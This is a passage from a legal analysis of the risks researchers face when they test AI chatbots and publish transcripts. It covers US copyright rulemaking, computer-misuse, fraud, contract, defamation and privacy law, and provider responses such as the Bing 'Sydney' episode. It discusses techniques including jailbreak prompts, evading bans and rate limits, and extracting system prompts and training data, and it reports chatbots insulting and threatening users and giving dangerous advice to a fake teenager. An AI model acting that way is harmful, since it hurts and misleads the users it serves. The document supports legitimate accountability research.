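The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the only AI research proposal in that round. Jonathan Weiss, who filed the petition, asked for an exemption for bypassing access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. Several organisations then argued that the exemption should also cover research on other harmful outputs, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. These organisations included HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection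 for security researchers. A group of academics that included Shayne Longpre supported the wider exemption and suggested the name "trustworthiness" research.

ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, objected that the proposal had no clear limits. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover disc players with AI features. A coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II argued that the petitioners had not identified any digital locks they needed to break. The coalition also said that the real obstacle was providers' terms, and that the Copyright Office has no power to excuse anyone from a contract.

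The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office in support of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. The Register of Copyrights agreed that this research was valuable and found that it was probably lawful under copyright law, but she recommended refusing the exemption. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted her recommendations, effective 28 October 2024.

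#### Why the Register refused

Her main reason was that section 1201 did not cause the suspended accounts, rate limits and unannounced model changes that researchers had described. These problems exist because the provider runs the model on its own machines, and they would continue without section 1201. The academics had weakened their case by arguing, as the Knight First Amendment Institute post did, that the prospect of losing an account may be enough to deter researchers.

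The Register also examined the evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Researchers in one study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiments, partly because repeated attempts to get past its safeguards led to suspension. They did not say that they had considered getting around the suspension or that fear of the law had stopped them. The image service Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts, which Midjourney also banned, but he finished the project. The Register found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201.

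She did not require examples of lawsuits or threatening letters, but she gave weight to the lack of any concrete example of abandoned research. That standard is hard to meet because chilling effects seldom leave a record. She also objected that most of what the researchers described did not violate section 1201, and a well-documented case of abandoned research would not have answered that objection. She added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by suggesting that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

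#### What counts as circumvention

The Register's conclusions about particular techniques may be more useful to researchers than the exemption would have been:

| What the researcher does | The Register's view in 2024 | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, or uses a colleague's account | Not circumvention | The login system receives valid credentials and works normally |
| Spaces out automated requests to stay within a rate limit | Not circumvention | This is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it |
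| Evades a rate limit by changing internet addresses | Probably not circumvention | The limit does not appear to be an effective access control |
| Writes prompts intended to defeat safeguards | Probably not circumvention | The system appears to process them like any other prompt |
| Retrains a model so that its safety training weakens | Probably not circumvention | Safety training is unlikely to be an access control, and harmless retraining can weaken it too |
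| Hacks the login system | Could be circumvention | A login is a typical access control |

On prompts, the Register reasoned that safeguards do not require users to supply anything to gain access. A nearly unlimited variety of prompts pass through the filters, some by accident. A cleverly worded question may defeat a filter's purpose, but the filter has still processed the question and let it through. This reasoning would also help someone accused under the CFAA, though she was not interpreting that Act.

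The Register found that section 1201 did not cover people who return after a ban, but noted that she was not approving of their return. Under *Power Ventures*, they might still be liable under the CFAA.

In a post, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the outcome as a clarification and suggested that researchers who face threats under section 1201 could now call them baseless. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the post, had spoken for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearings. The post slightly overstates the outcome in places. For example, it lists bypassing rate limits among the techniques that the office cleared, but the Register considered only two ways of doing so, one of them on what she called a "thin" record.

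#### What stayed uncertain

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that the Register has to consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her that opening new accounts and evading rate limits were not circumvention. But it argued that if a developer has trained a model not to reveal its system prompt, using a specially written prompt to obtain the text does circumvent a technical measure. The Register thought this unlikely on the evidence she had. Research that extracts system prompts therefore has the least certain legal status under both section 1201 and the CFAA.

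NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law had deterred them. In its view, contractual bans did not settle the matter, because breaking a user agreement may cost less than violating section 1201. Section 1201 allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of the student's 2,000 conversations as a separate act, the total would be between $400,000 and $5 million.

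As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register to interpret the existing exemption for good-faith security research as covering some research on bias. It suggested that a discriminatory output might be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. She also pointed out that the exemption applies only to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test, which would rule out most work on hosted chatbots. She said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for research on other people's servers, where somebody else pays for the computing.

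Other questions went unanswered because the evidence was thin. Nobody has settled whether copyright protects a language model, or whether a person who chats with one over the internet "accesses" it in the legal sense. The Register considered only models that run on a provider's servers, so her conclusions offer little guidance on models built into a talking toy or a car. A court could also disagree with any of her findings.

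The student's persona and questions raise no real problem under section 1201, but the script might, depending on how it gets access to the chat product. If it logs in with the student's own password, the Register's reasoning about valid credentials applies. The student is in a weaker position if the script defeats a test meant to check that the user is human. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in California found that a ticket-buying program that got past such a test had probably violated section 1201.

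### The 2027 round of exemptions

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due by 24 August 2026. On 28 October the office announced ten proposed classes for public comment. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Final replies are due on 22 March.

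*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter's summary of the notice, names several of the ten classes, including captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of those concerns research on AI models, but one of the unnamed classes might. If none does, supporters of an AI research exemption have missed the deadline for this round and would ordinarily have to wait for the next.

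The exemption for good-faith security research looks likely to continue. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewal would not change the wording, so the exemption would still cover only research into security flaws on devices that the researcher owns or is allowed to test.

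One passage in the October notice does mention AI. Gayed quotes the office as confirming that an existing exemption for text and data mining allows researchers to get round digital locks to compile training data. That exemption is for academics at nonprofit institutions who analyse collections of films or books, and it does not cover questioning a chatbot.

### Britain and Portugal

British law gives a researcher fewer arguments in their defence. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person overcame a technical barrier or did any damage, and the Act contains no defence for research in the public interest.

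Access is unauthorised under the Act if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question". A provider could argue that it consented to people typing questions but not to scripts, so the student's automated conversations were a different kind of access. American courts would probably treat that limit as a restriction on use, but the British wording leaves more room for the provider's argument. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), which concerned another offence in the same Act, the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email did not extend to a flood of messages sent to disrupt it. The student does not intend to disrupt anything, which ought to matter, but the case shows that consent can depend on how someone uses an open channel.

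In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. Such a defence would help security researchers far more than people studying bias or bad advice, because a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, for example, is not a vulnerability in the usual sense.

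Portugal already exempts some security research from punishment, under an article that a decree-law of December 2025 added to its cybercrime statute. The researcher's only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may earn no more than their normal pay from the work. They may do only what is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting the service or altering data, and may not use methods such as phishing or stealing passwords. They must report what they find immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, keep the data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

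A security researcher in Portugal therefore has better protection than the American charging policy offers, because a minister or prosecutor cannot simply withdraw a statute. The student would gain very little from it, since unhelpful answers to a teenager are probably not a vulnerability, and publishing all 2,000 transcripts would be hard to reconcile with the duty of confidentiality. The Portuguese conditions suit someone who has found one flaw and wants the owner to fix it, but behavioural researchers often want to publish a pattern that has no single fix.

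### Anti-fraud law

Laws against fraud pose a separate problem because some research involves lying. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) argues that researchers have paid much less attention to these laws than to the CFAA and section 1201. Many ordinary methods, including tests with invented accounts, audits of AI systems and attacks on them, use false identities and false information. A researcher who has avoided violating the CFAA may still face a fraud claim, because permission to use a computer is not a defense to a charge of having lied to get it.

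The broadest federal offence is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements, using electronic communications across state lines. The false statement must be material, meaning it could influence the other side's decision, and the person must intend to defraud. Most research lacks at least one of these elements. A tester who poses as a teenager to see how a chatbot answers usually wants information about the chatbot, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's replies count as the provider's property.

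Paying for the service does not entirely remove the risk of a fraud charge. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about contractors who lied about their suppliers to win painting work in Philadelphia, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to show that the contractors intended to cause a financial loss. By the same reasoning, a researcher who lied to obtain a paid account could not defend against the charge simply by showing that they had paid full price. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the researcher intended to defraud the provider of property, and a published study that explains the deception would be weak evidence of that intent.

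The legal risk therefore depends heavily on when and why the student lied. The student gave truthful details when opening the account and claimed to be 15 only later, in conversation with the model. The provider had already sold the subscription, so the claim did not help the student obtain it. Opening an account in the name of an imaginary teenager would be riskier, because the provider might have refused the sale if it had known the truth. Using a false identity to collect free credits would be riskier still, because the lie would have obtained something of monetary value.

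## Legal claims that can follow publication of a transcript

Computer-misuse and fraud law concern how a researcher obtained a transcript. Publishing it can bring further claims from the provider and from people who appear in the transcript or whose text it reproduces. No well-known AI lawsuit involves a provider suing a researcher for publishing a model's replies, so the best guides are cases about other kinds of data or defendants.

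### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, a provider must show that the researcher agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss that the law will compensate. The student in the invented case agreed to the terms by opening the account, and using a script to operate the chat product would probably break them. The provider would have more trouble proving a loss of that kind. Bad publicity may drive customers away, but the closest decided case suggests that the provider can't recover the lost revenue through a contract claim.

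The defendant in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* is the campaign group that later tested chatbots from accounts posing as 13-year-olds. When the group opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms that banned scraping, which means copying data from a site by automated means. In February 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), the group reported that ten accounts he had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had collected the accounts' posts with a scraping tool. X sued that July, alleging that it had lost at least tens of millions of dollars and that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing the group's publications.

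X sued the group for breach of contract, for violating the CFAA, and on two further grounds over data that the group had accessed with another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the group had published something false. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, rejected all four claims in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024).

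#### Why X could not recover its lost advertising

Contract damages usually cover only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. According to Courthouse News, Breyer told X's lawyer at the hearing that X could not collect "one dime" unless its losses met that test. He later ruled that they did not. In 2019 the group could not have known that Twitter would change hands and readmit the people the group later wrote about, so it could not have expected a breach of the scraping rule to drive advertisers away.

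Breyer also relied on the First Amendment, which stops claimants from using another kind of claim to avoid the strict requirements of defamation law. HackerNoon's *Analyzing Constitutional Law in Breach of Contract Claims*, which reprints this part of the order, traces the principle to a 1988 Supreme Court ruling in favour of *Hustler* magazine. The advertisers had reacted to the group's reports, not the scraping, so X would have lost nothing if the group had copied the posts without publishing its reports. In another passage reprinted by HackerNoon, Breyer applied the same principle to the claims over the borrowed Brandwatch login.

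X then asked to amend its complaint to claim the cost of responding to the scraping. Breyer refused. The group had used Twitter's own search tool to collect 9,615 public posts, and he found it implausible that this had taken up dozens of hours of staff time, let alone more than a hundred. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, which quotes the order at length, points to a footnote in which Breyer rejected the idea that a company can spend money in response to any breach of its terms and then recover it from the user.

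#### How far the ruling would help an AI researcher

The argument about foreseeability would help the student less than it helped the group. The student opened the account to test the chatbot and publish the results, and could have predicted then that the results might embarrass the provider. The First Amendment argument does not depend on what anyone foresaw, so it would be the better defence. Goldman is also uneasy about the foreseeability reasoning. He thinks Breyer may have confused whether a breach caused harm with how to calculate damages, and he doubts that a different judge would reach the same result on different facts.

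Scale and purpose would matter too. Breyer contrasted the group's work with large commercial scraping, which could plausibly overload a platform. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal court held in 2022 that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. The student's 2,000 conversations also use computing power. The provider could price this at its API rates, which would probably come to hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand if the conversations were long.

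A company can avoid having to show that its losses were foreseeable by fixing the amount of damages in the contract. X did this in late 2024, when it set a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. Courts will not enforce an amount that is really a penalty, but a researcher planning a very large study has reason to check for such a clause.

Copyright law may also override a provider's contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, another judge of the same federal court dismissed X's complaint against a seller of scraped data and scraping tools. X lost partly because it misunderstood copyright law, according to Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). Users own their posts on X, and the judge would not let X use its terms to create something like a private copyright in them. OpenAI and Anthropic assign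 their rights in a model's replies to the customer, so a researcher could make a similar argument if either company tried to stop people copying those replies.

X appealed Breyer's ruling. ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) argues that contract terms which chill speech in the public interest are void in California. If the court agreed, researchers would have more protection than Breyer gave them, because his ruling on damages leaves the ban on scraping in force and a provider can still close the account. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's case at oral argument. One questioned the contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. No news of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. For now Breyer's order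 stands, but other judges do not have to follow it.

### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

A SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought to wear down a critic. The claimant may sue without expecting to win, because the cost of defending the suit can be enough to silence the critic. A California statute lets the defendant ask for early dismissal. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech, or an act in furtherance of speech, on a public issue. The claimant must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the court strikes the claim and the claimant normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

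Breyer used this statute to strike out the contract claim and the two claims over Brandwatch. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), which wrote a brief he cited, reports that he treated the group's newsgathering as protected conduct along with its writing. He did so even though X called the methods improper. By the same reasoning, the statute should cover a researcher's prompts as well as the published transcripts, even if the prompts broke the provider's terms.

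The statute has some large gaps. It does not apply to federal claims, and Congress has passed no equivalent, so Breyer had to dismiss the CFAA claim under the ordinary rules. It also gives small defendants no special immunity. Breyer acknowledged a "David and Goliath dynamic" in the case but added, in a passage HackerNoon reprints, that big companies may sue small nonprofits if the suit is otherwise sound.

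Protection also depends on where the case is heard. xAI's terms name Texas, which has a similar statute, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas held in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that the statute does not apply in federal court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, and an arbitrator might decide that a statute written for courts does not apply there either. In the European Union, a 2024 directive requires member states to let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded suits of this kind early, but only in cross-border cases.

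X's lawsuits against Media Matters, an American group that monitors the media, show how much it can matter where a claim is brought. In 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, and X sued in several countries. A judge in California ordered X to stop pursuing the foreign cases. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. X could therefore continue in Ireland and Singapore. *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight. Few independent researchers could afford even the first few months of such a case.

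### Copyright in the replies and in other people's text

Anyone who sues for copyright infringement must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected material. A provider would probably fail on ownership, because it has usually assigned its rights to the customer and may never have had any. A federal court held in 2023 that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). If a model wrote a reply without enough human creative input, American copyright does not protect it.

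The rule protects the student from the provider but also leaves the student with little control over the replies. Another researcher, or a company training a model, could copy them without infringing copyright. The student may own copyright in the scripted prompts if they are original enough, and in a creative selection or arrangement of the transcripts, though publishing all 2,000 in chronological order involves little selection.

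A model can also reproduce text that a person did write. If a transcript contains most of a song or a newspaper article, publishing it makes a new copy, and the owner doesn't have to prove that the researcher meant any harm. For works that the owner registered in time, American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The main defence is fair use, which is more likely to cover criticism and research but generally becomes weaker as the copied portion grows. Quoting a few lines is usually enough to prove that a model has memorised a song.

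Giella describes a separate dispute about whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. American courts have not settled it, and in September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Even a complete victory for OpenAI would not excuse a researcher who posts an entire article that a model has reproduced, because posting the article is a separate act of copying.

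Copyright owners have so far shown more interest in pursuing the companies than the people who publish their models' output. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, published images that closely resembled frames from well-known films. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025 over its copies of their characters, but they did not sue Southen. They had an obvious reason not to, since his images helped to show what Midjourney could produce. That reason would not apply to someone who posted whole novels and described this as research.

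### Leaked system prompts

A system prompt is more likely than a reply to have a human author, so the provider may own copyright in it. The provider might also claim it as a trade secret. Under American federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant obtained it by improper means, such as misrepresentation, or disclosed it knowing that someone else had obtained it that way.

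A researcher could reply that the provider did little to keep the text secret, since it gave the text to a program that millions of strangers use. Under the federal statute, reverse engineering is also not in itself improper, although many providers' terms forbid it. Some system prompts are already public, such as those Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat apps. A model may also produce a convincing but inaccurate version of its system prompt, in which case the researcher has revealed less than it seems.

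At least one company has brought this kind of claim, though against a competitor. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued Pathway Medical, alleging that someone at the company used a doctor's credentials to get access and then tried to extract the system prompt. These are only allegations. A researcher who logged in truthfully and had no product to sell would be in a much better position.

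People who only republish a leaked prompt have a further defence. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. The ruling does not protect the person who extracted the prompt. It is also of little help to an external evaluator or employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The provider may not need trade-secret law to sue them, because disclosing the prompt would breach that agreement.

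### Defamation

#### False statements about real people

A person who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault and, in most cases, caused them harm. Public figures must also show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Repeating someone else's false statement can also be defamation, so a researcher who publishes a transcript could be liable even if a model generated the words.

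Context is usually the best defence. If a researcher presents an accusation as an example of something a model invented, readers have no reason to believe it. The danger is greater in a large unedited collection, where someone searching for a neighbour's name could find a reply alleging fraud, with no warning nearby that it is false. Removing the name does almost no harm to the research, unless the study is about that person.

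In the best-known American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 about a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl checked the accusation and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because Riehl had not believed the reply. If Riehl had printed the accusation as fact, Walters would have had a much more conventional claim against him.

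English law is harder on defendants in that they have to prove a statement was true. But it requires the claimant to show serious harm, and it protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals unless the author acted with malice. A blog post or a public folder of transcripts would not have that protection, though a separate defence covers publication in the public interest.

#### A provider's complaint about its product

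A provider could also sue over false statements about its own conduct or product. The obvious defence is that the account is accurate, which is why X's choice of claims mattered so much to Breyer. "If CCDH's publications were defamatory, that would be one thing," he wrote, in a passage that YubaNet published, before noting that X had carefully avoided calling them defamatory.

But a report can mislead even when its transcripts are genuine. Suppose the student's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40 of 2,000 conversations, and the headline is that it "tells teenagers how to starve themselves". The 40 transcripts may be authentic, but a reader could reasonably take the headline to describe what the chatbot usually does. X made a similar complaint about Media Matters. It alleged that Media Matters had set up an account to follow extremist content and refreshed the feed until the advertisements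 appeared beside the posts, but it did not deny that they had appeared there.

The student's best evidence would be the full record, including the 1,960 harmless conversations. Since a model's replies vary, the student probably couldn't reproduce the 40 bad conversations in front of a judge. The provider may also have logs, which would help the student if the published transcripts were accurate but would reveal any edits.

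### Transcripts of real users

The student's transcripts involve a computer program and an invented teenager, so the conversations have no human participant whose privacy the student must protect. A researcher who publishes real people's conversations must consider the privacy of both the users and the people they mention. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their colleagues, and the colleagues have not consented to any of it.

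In the European Union and Britain, data-protection law applies to information about any living person who can be identified, whether or not the transcript includes a name. A researcher needs a lawful basis, such as consent, for collecting and publishing this information, and an additional one for sensitive details such as health. Exemptions for research, journalism and academic writing vary between countries and rarely excuse careless publication. A person distressed by a breach can claim compensation, and regulators can impose fines.

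The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but in many states a person can sue over the disclosure of private facts if the disclosure would be highly offensive and the facts are not of legitimate public concern. Federally funded research must also meet ethics rules. Under these rules, work that uses identifiable private information about living people generally counts as research on human subjects, and an ethics committee must usually consider it.

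Finding a conversation online does not remove these duties. In 2025 people discovered that search engines were listing thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link, some of them very personal. The users had made the pages public, but many probably did not expect strangers to collect them. (The student's own transcripts could raise a small version of the same problem if a reply happened to include a real person's address or phone number.)

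#### The Tumbler Ridge logs

A court recently had to decide how much of one user's ChatGPT logs to make public. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California, and OpenAI asked the court to keep her chat logs sealed.

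On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). To keep them secret, OpenAI had to show specific and compelling reasons that outweighed the public's customary access to court records. The company cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications.

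Corley found that none of these was enough. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The requests had been pending for more than a month, and no one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. Corley thought a blanket request was "particularly inappropriate" because many of the conversations had already appeared in the press.

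Corley allowed redaction where the text might help someone commit violence, but not merely because it was disturbing. She kept conversations with practical guidance on weapons and explosives sealed while the parties worked out a narrower proposal. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The lawsuits are partly about how ChatGPT responded to a user who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems, so the public could not understand the case without those exchanges.

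The court released the logs on 8 December. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* that they include Van Rootselaar's diagnoses of autism, depression and ADHD and her use of drugs. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had encouraged her to seek outside help more than 500 times. Someone who read only the most violent excerpts would not know this, though it does not answer the plaintiffs' case.

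The ruling does not give researchers a general right to publish users' conversations. Corley started from a presumption that court records are open, which does not apply to chats stored on a researcher's computer. The user was also dead, and nobody argued for her privacy. A researcher can now quote the released logs at fairly low legal risk, but relatives or classmates who appear in them may have their own privacy interests.

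### The claims ranked by precedent

Precedent gives the strongest support to claims by outsiders, and the student can avoid most of those by checking the transcripts before publishing them. The provider's claims are weaker, apart from a modest claim for the direct cost of a breach:

| Claim, from best to worst supported | What precedent supports | The student's position |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in someone else's text | Long-established liability for publishing copies, subject to fair use | Low risk unless a reply reproduces a long passage |
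| Privacy of real users | Established duties, strongest in Europe | Little risk, since the teenager is invented |
| Defamation of a real person | Established liability for repeating false statements | Low risk if the student removes names or marks false claims clearly |
| Contract: direct cost of the breach | *hiQ* supports claims against commercial scrapers; Breyer rejected X's claim over a small collection | A script probably breaks the terms, but the provable loss is small |
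| Defamation of the provider | Possible only if the report is false or misleading | Weak claim if the student reports all 2,000 results fairly |
| Trade secret in a system prompt | Largely untested against researchers | Does not arise, because the student did not seek the prompt |
| Contract: harm from criticism | Breyer rejected it; appeal apparently undecided | Weak claim, though expensive to defend |
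| Provider's copyright in the replies | The human-author rule points against it | Very weak claim |

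## How providers have responded to transcripts published by outsiders

A provider that dislikes a published transcript can close the researcher's account, sue, challenge the evidence in public or change the product. In five disputes between 2023 and 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly challenged the evidence and changed their products, and neither company is known to have sued the people who published the transcripts.

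### Bing and "Sydney" (2023)

In February 2023 Microsoft let journalists and a limited number of other testers use a chatbot in its Bing search engine that was built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours on the evening of 14 February. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it, and its replies included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. The newspaper published the whole conversation, about 10,000 words, and Roose later discussed it in an interview with The Ringer (2023).

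Other testers had similar experiences. O'Brien's Associated Press article *Is Bing too belligerent?* described replies that insulted users' looks, threatened their reputations or compared them to Hitler.

Microsoft's first response was friendly. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose he was glad the conversation was "happening out in the open" and said nobody could have discovered such things in a laboratory (Mollman, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, 2023). But he also put some of the responsibility on the user, saying that the more someone teases a chatbot away from reality, the further it goes.

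Microsoft made the same argument in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could be "prompted/provoked" into replies that did not match its intended tone, but that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it. Microsoft also thanked users who had tested the limits of the service and blogged about it.

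Microsoft is not known to have acted against Roose or O'Brien. The one person it may have acted against is Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had published the hidden instructions of Bing's chatbot. The newsletter RuntheAI reported that he then lost access to the chatbot. This is weak evidence, because the report is unconfirmed and a user can lose access to a preview for many reasons.

Within days, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The company said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After complaints on social media, it raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and it promised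 to bring back longer chats.

The limits probably reduced the hostile replies. They also prevented anyone who doubted Roose's transcript from holding a two-hour conversation to check it. The dispute ended without a legal claim, and the transcript stayed public.

### Training data from ChatGPT (2023)

Language models can memorise parts of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT would sometimes reproduce such passages word for word. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200 in usage fees. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and the rest at universities.

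The team followed coordinated disclosure, telling OpenAI about the flaw before publishing it. It found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix, a standard period in software security. It published the paper at the end of November, when it considered this safe, and argued that openness would draw attention to the privacy risks of training on sensitive data.

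OpenAI is not known to have suspended or threatened anyone on the team. But 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT had started to flag prompts like the team's as violating its terms of service and content policy. It is unclear whether OpenAI wrote a new rule or applied an old one to a new kind of prompt. If it applied an old one, researchers had little way of knowing beforehand that the prompts would break it.

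The flag makes it harder to check OpenAI's repair. A second team checking whether ChatGPT still released training data would have to risk its account by sending prompts that OpenAI now treats as a violation. The original team sent its prompts before OpenAI began flagging them. Blocking one kind of prompt also leaves the memorised text inside the model, and another prompt might extract it.

### The New York Times and the accusation of hacking (2024)

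The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than 100 examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, reproducing long passages from the newspaper's articles. The newspaper obtained them by giving the model the first few words or sentences of each article.

In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times lawsuit and said that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". In the motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI said that getting these "highly anomalous results" took "tens of thousands of attempts" and that the prompts exploited a bug it had committed to fixing. OpenAI did not invoke any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT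 to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

In its *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024), The New York Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had needed to question the model only because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on, and that it had told both companies about the infringement in April 2023, eight months before suing.

Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion to dismiss in April 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so OpenAI's account of how the exhibit was produced could not decide the motion. A detailed legal commentary, McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, does not mention the hacking accusation.

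The exhibit helped the newspaper. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement, under which a company is responsible for helping its users infringe. Stein refused, relying partly on the examples of copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as citing the "more than 100 pages" in Exhibit J. The examples were less useful for another claim, about copies distributed without their copyright notices. McCarthy explains that this claim failed because the model had reproduced only parts of the articles.

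The newspaper and other publishers then asked OpenAI for a sample of ChatGPT users' conversations, partly to answer the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence. They first wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. It later objected to handing over even those, which it described to the court as "private ChatGPT user conversations" (OpenAI, 2025). In January 2026, Stein upheld the order to produce them. He found that the magistrate judge had properly weighed users' privacy against the records' relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

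An independent researcher could not have obtained those records. When a provider calls a transcript anomalous, it usually holds the only data that could prove the claim, and OpenAI shared a sample only because a large lawsuit forced it to. The copyright dispute itself was still unresolved in autumn 2026.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's invented teenagers (2025)

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three imaginary 13-year-olds, one with mental health problems, one with an eating disorder and one interested in drugs. They recorded their screens during conversations of up to two hours, each guided by 20 prewritten prompts, and sometimes continued after ChatGPT refused.

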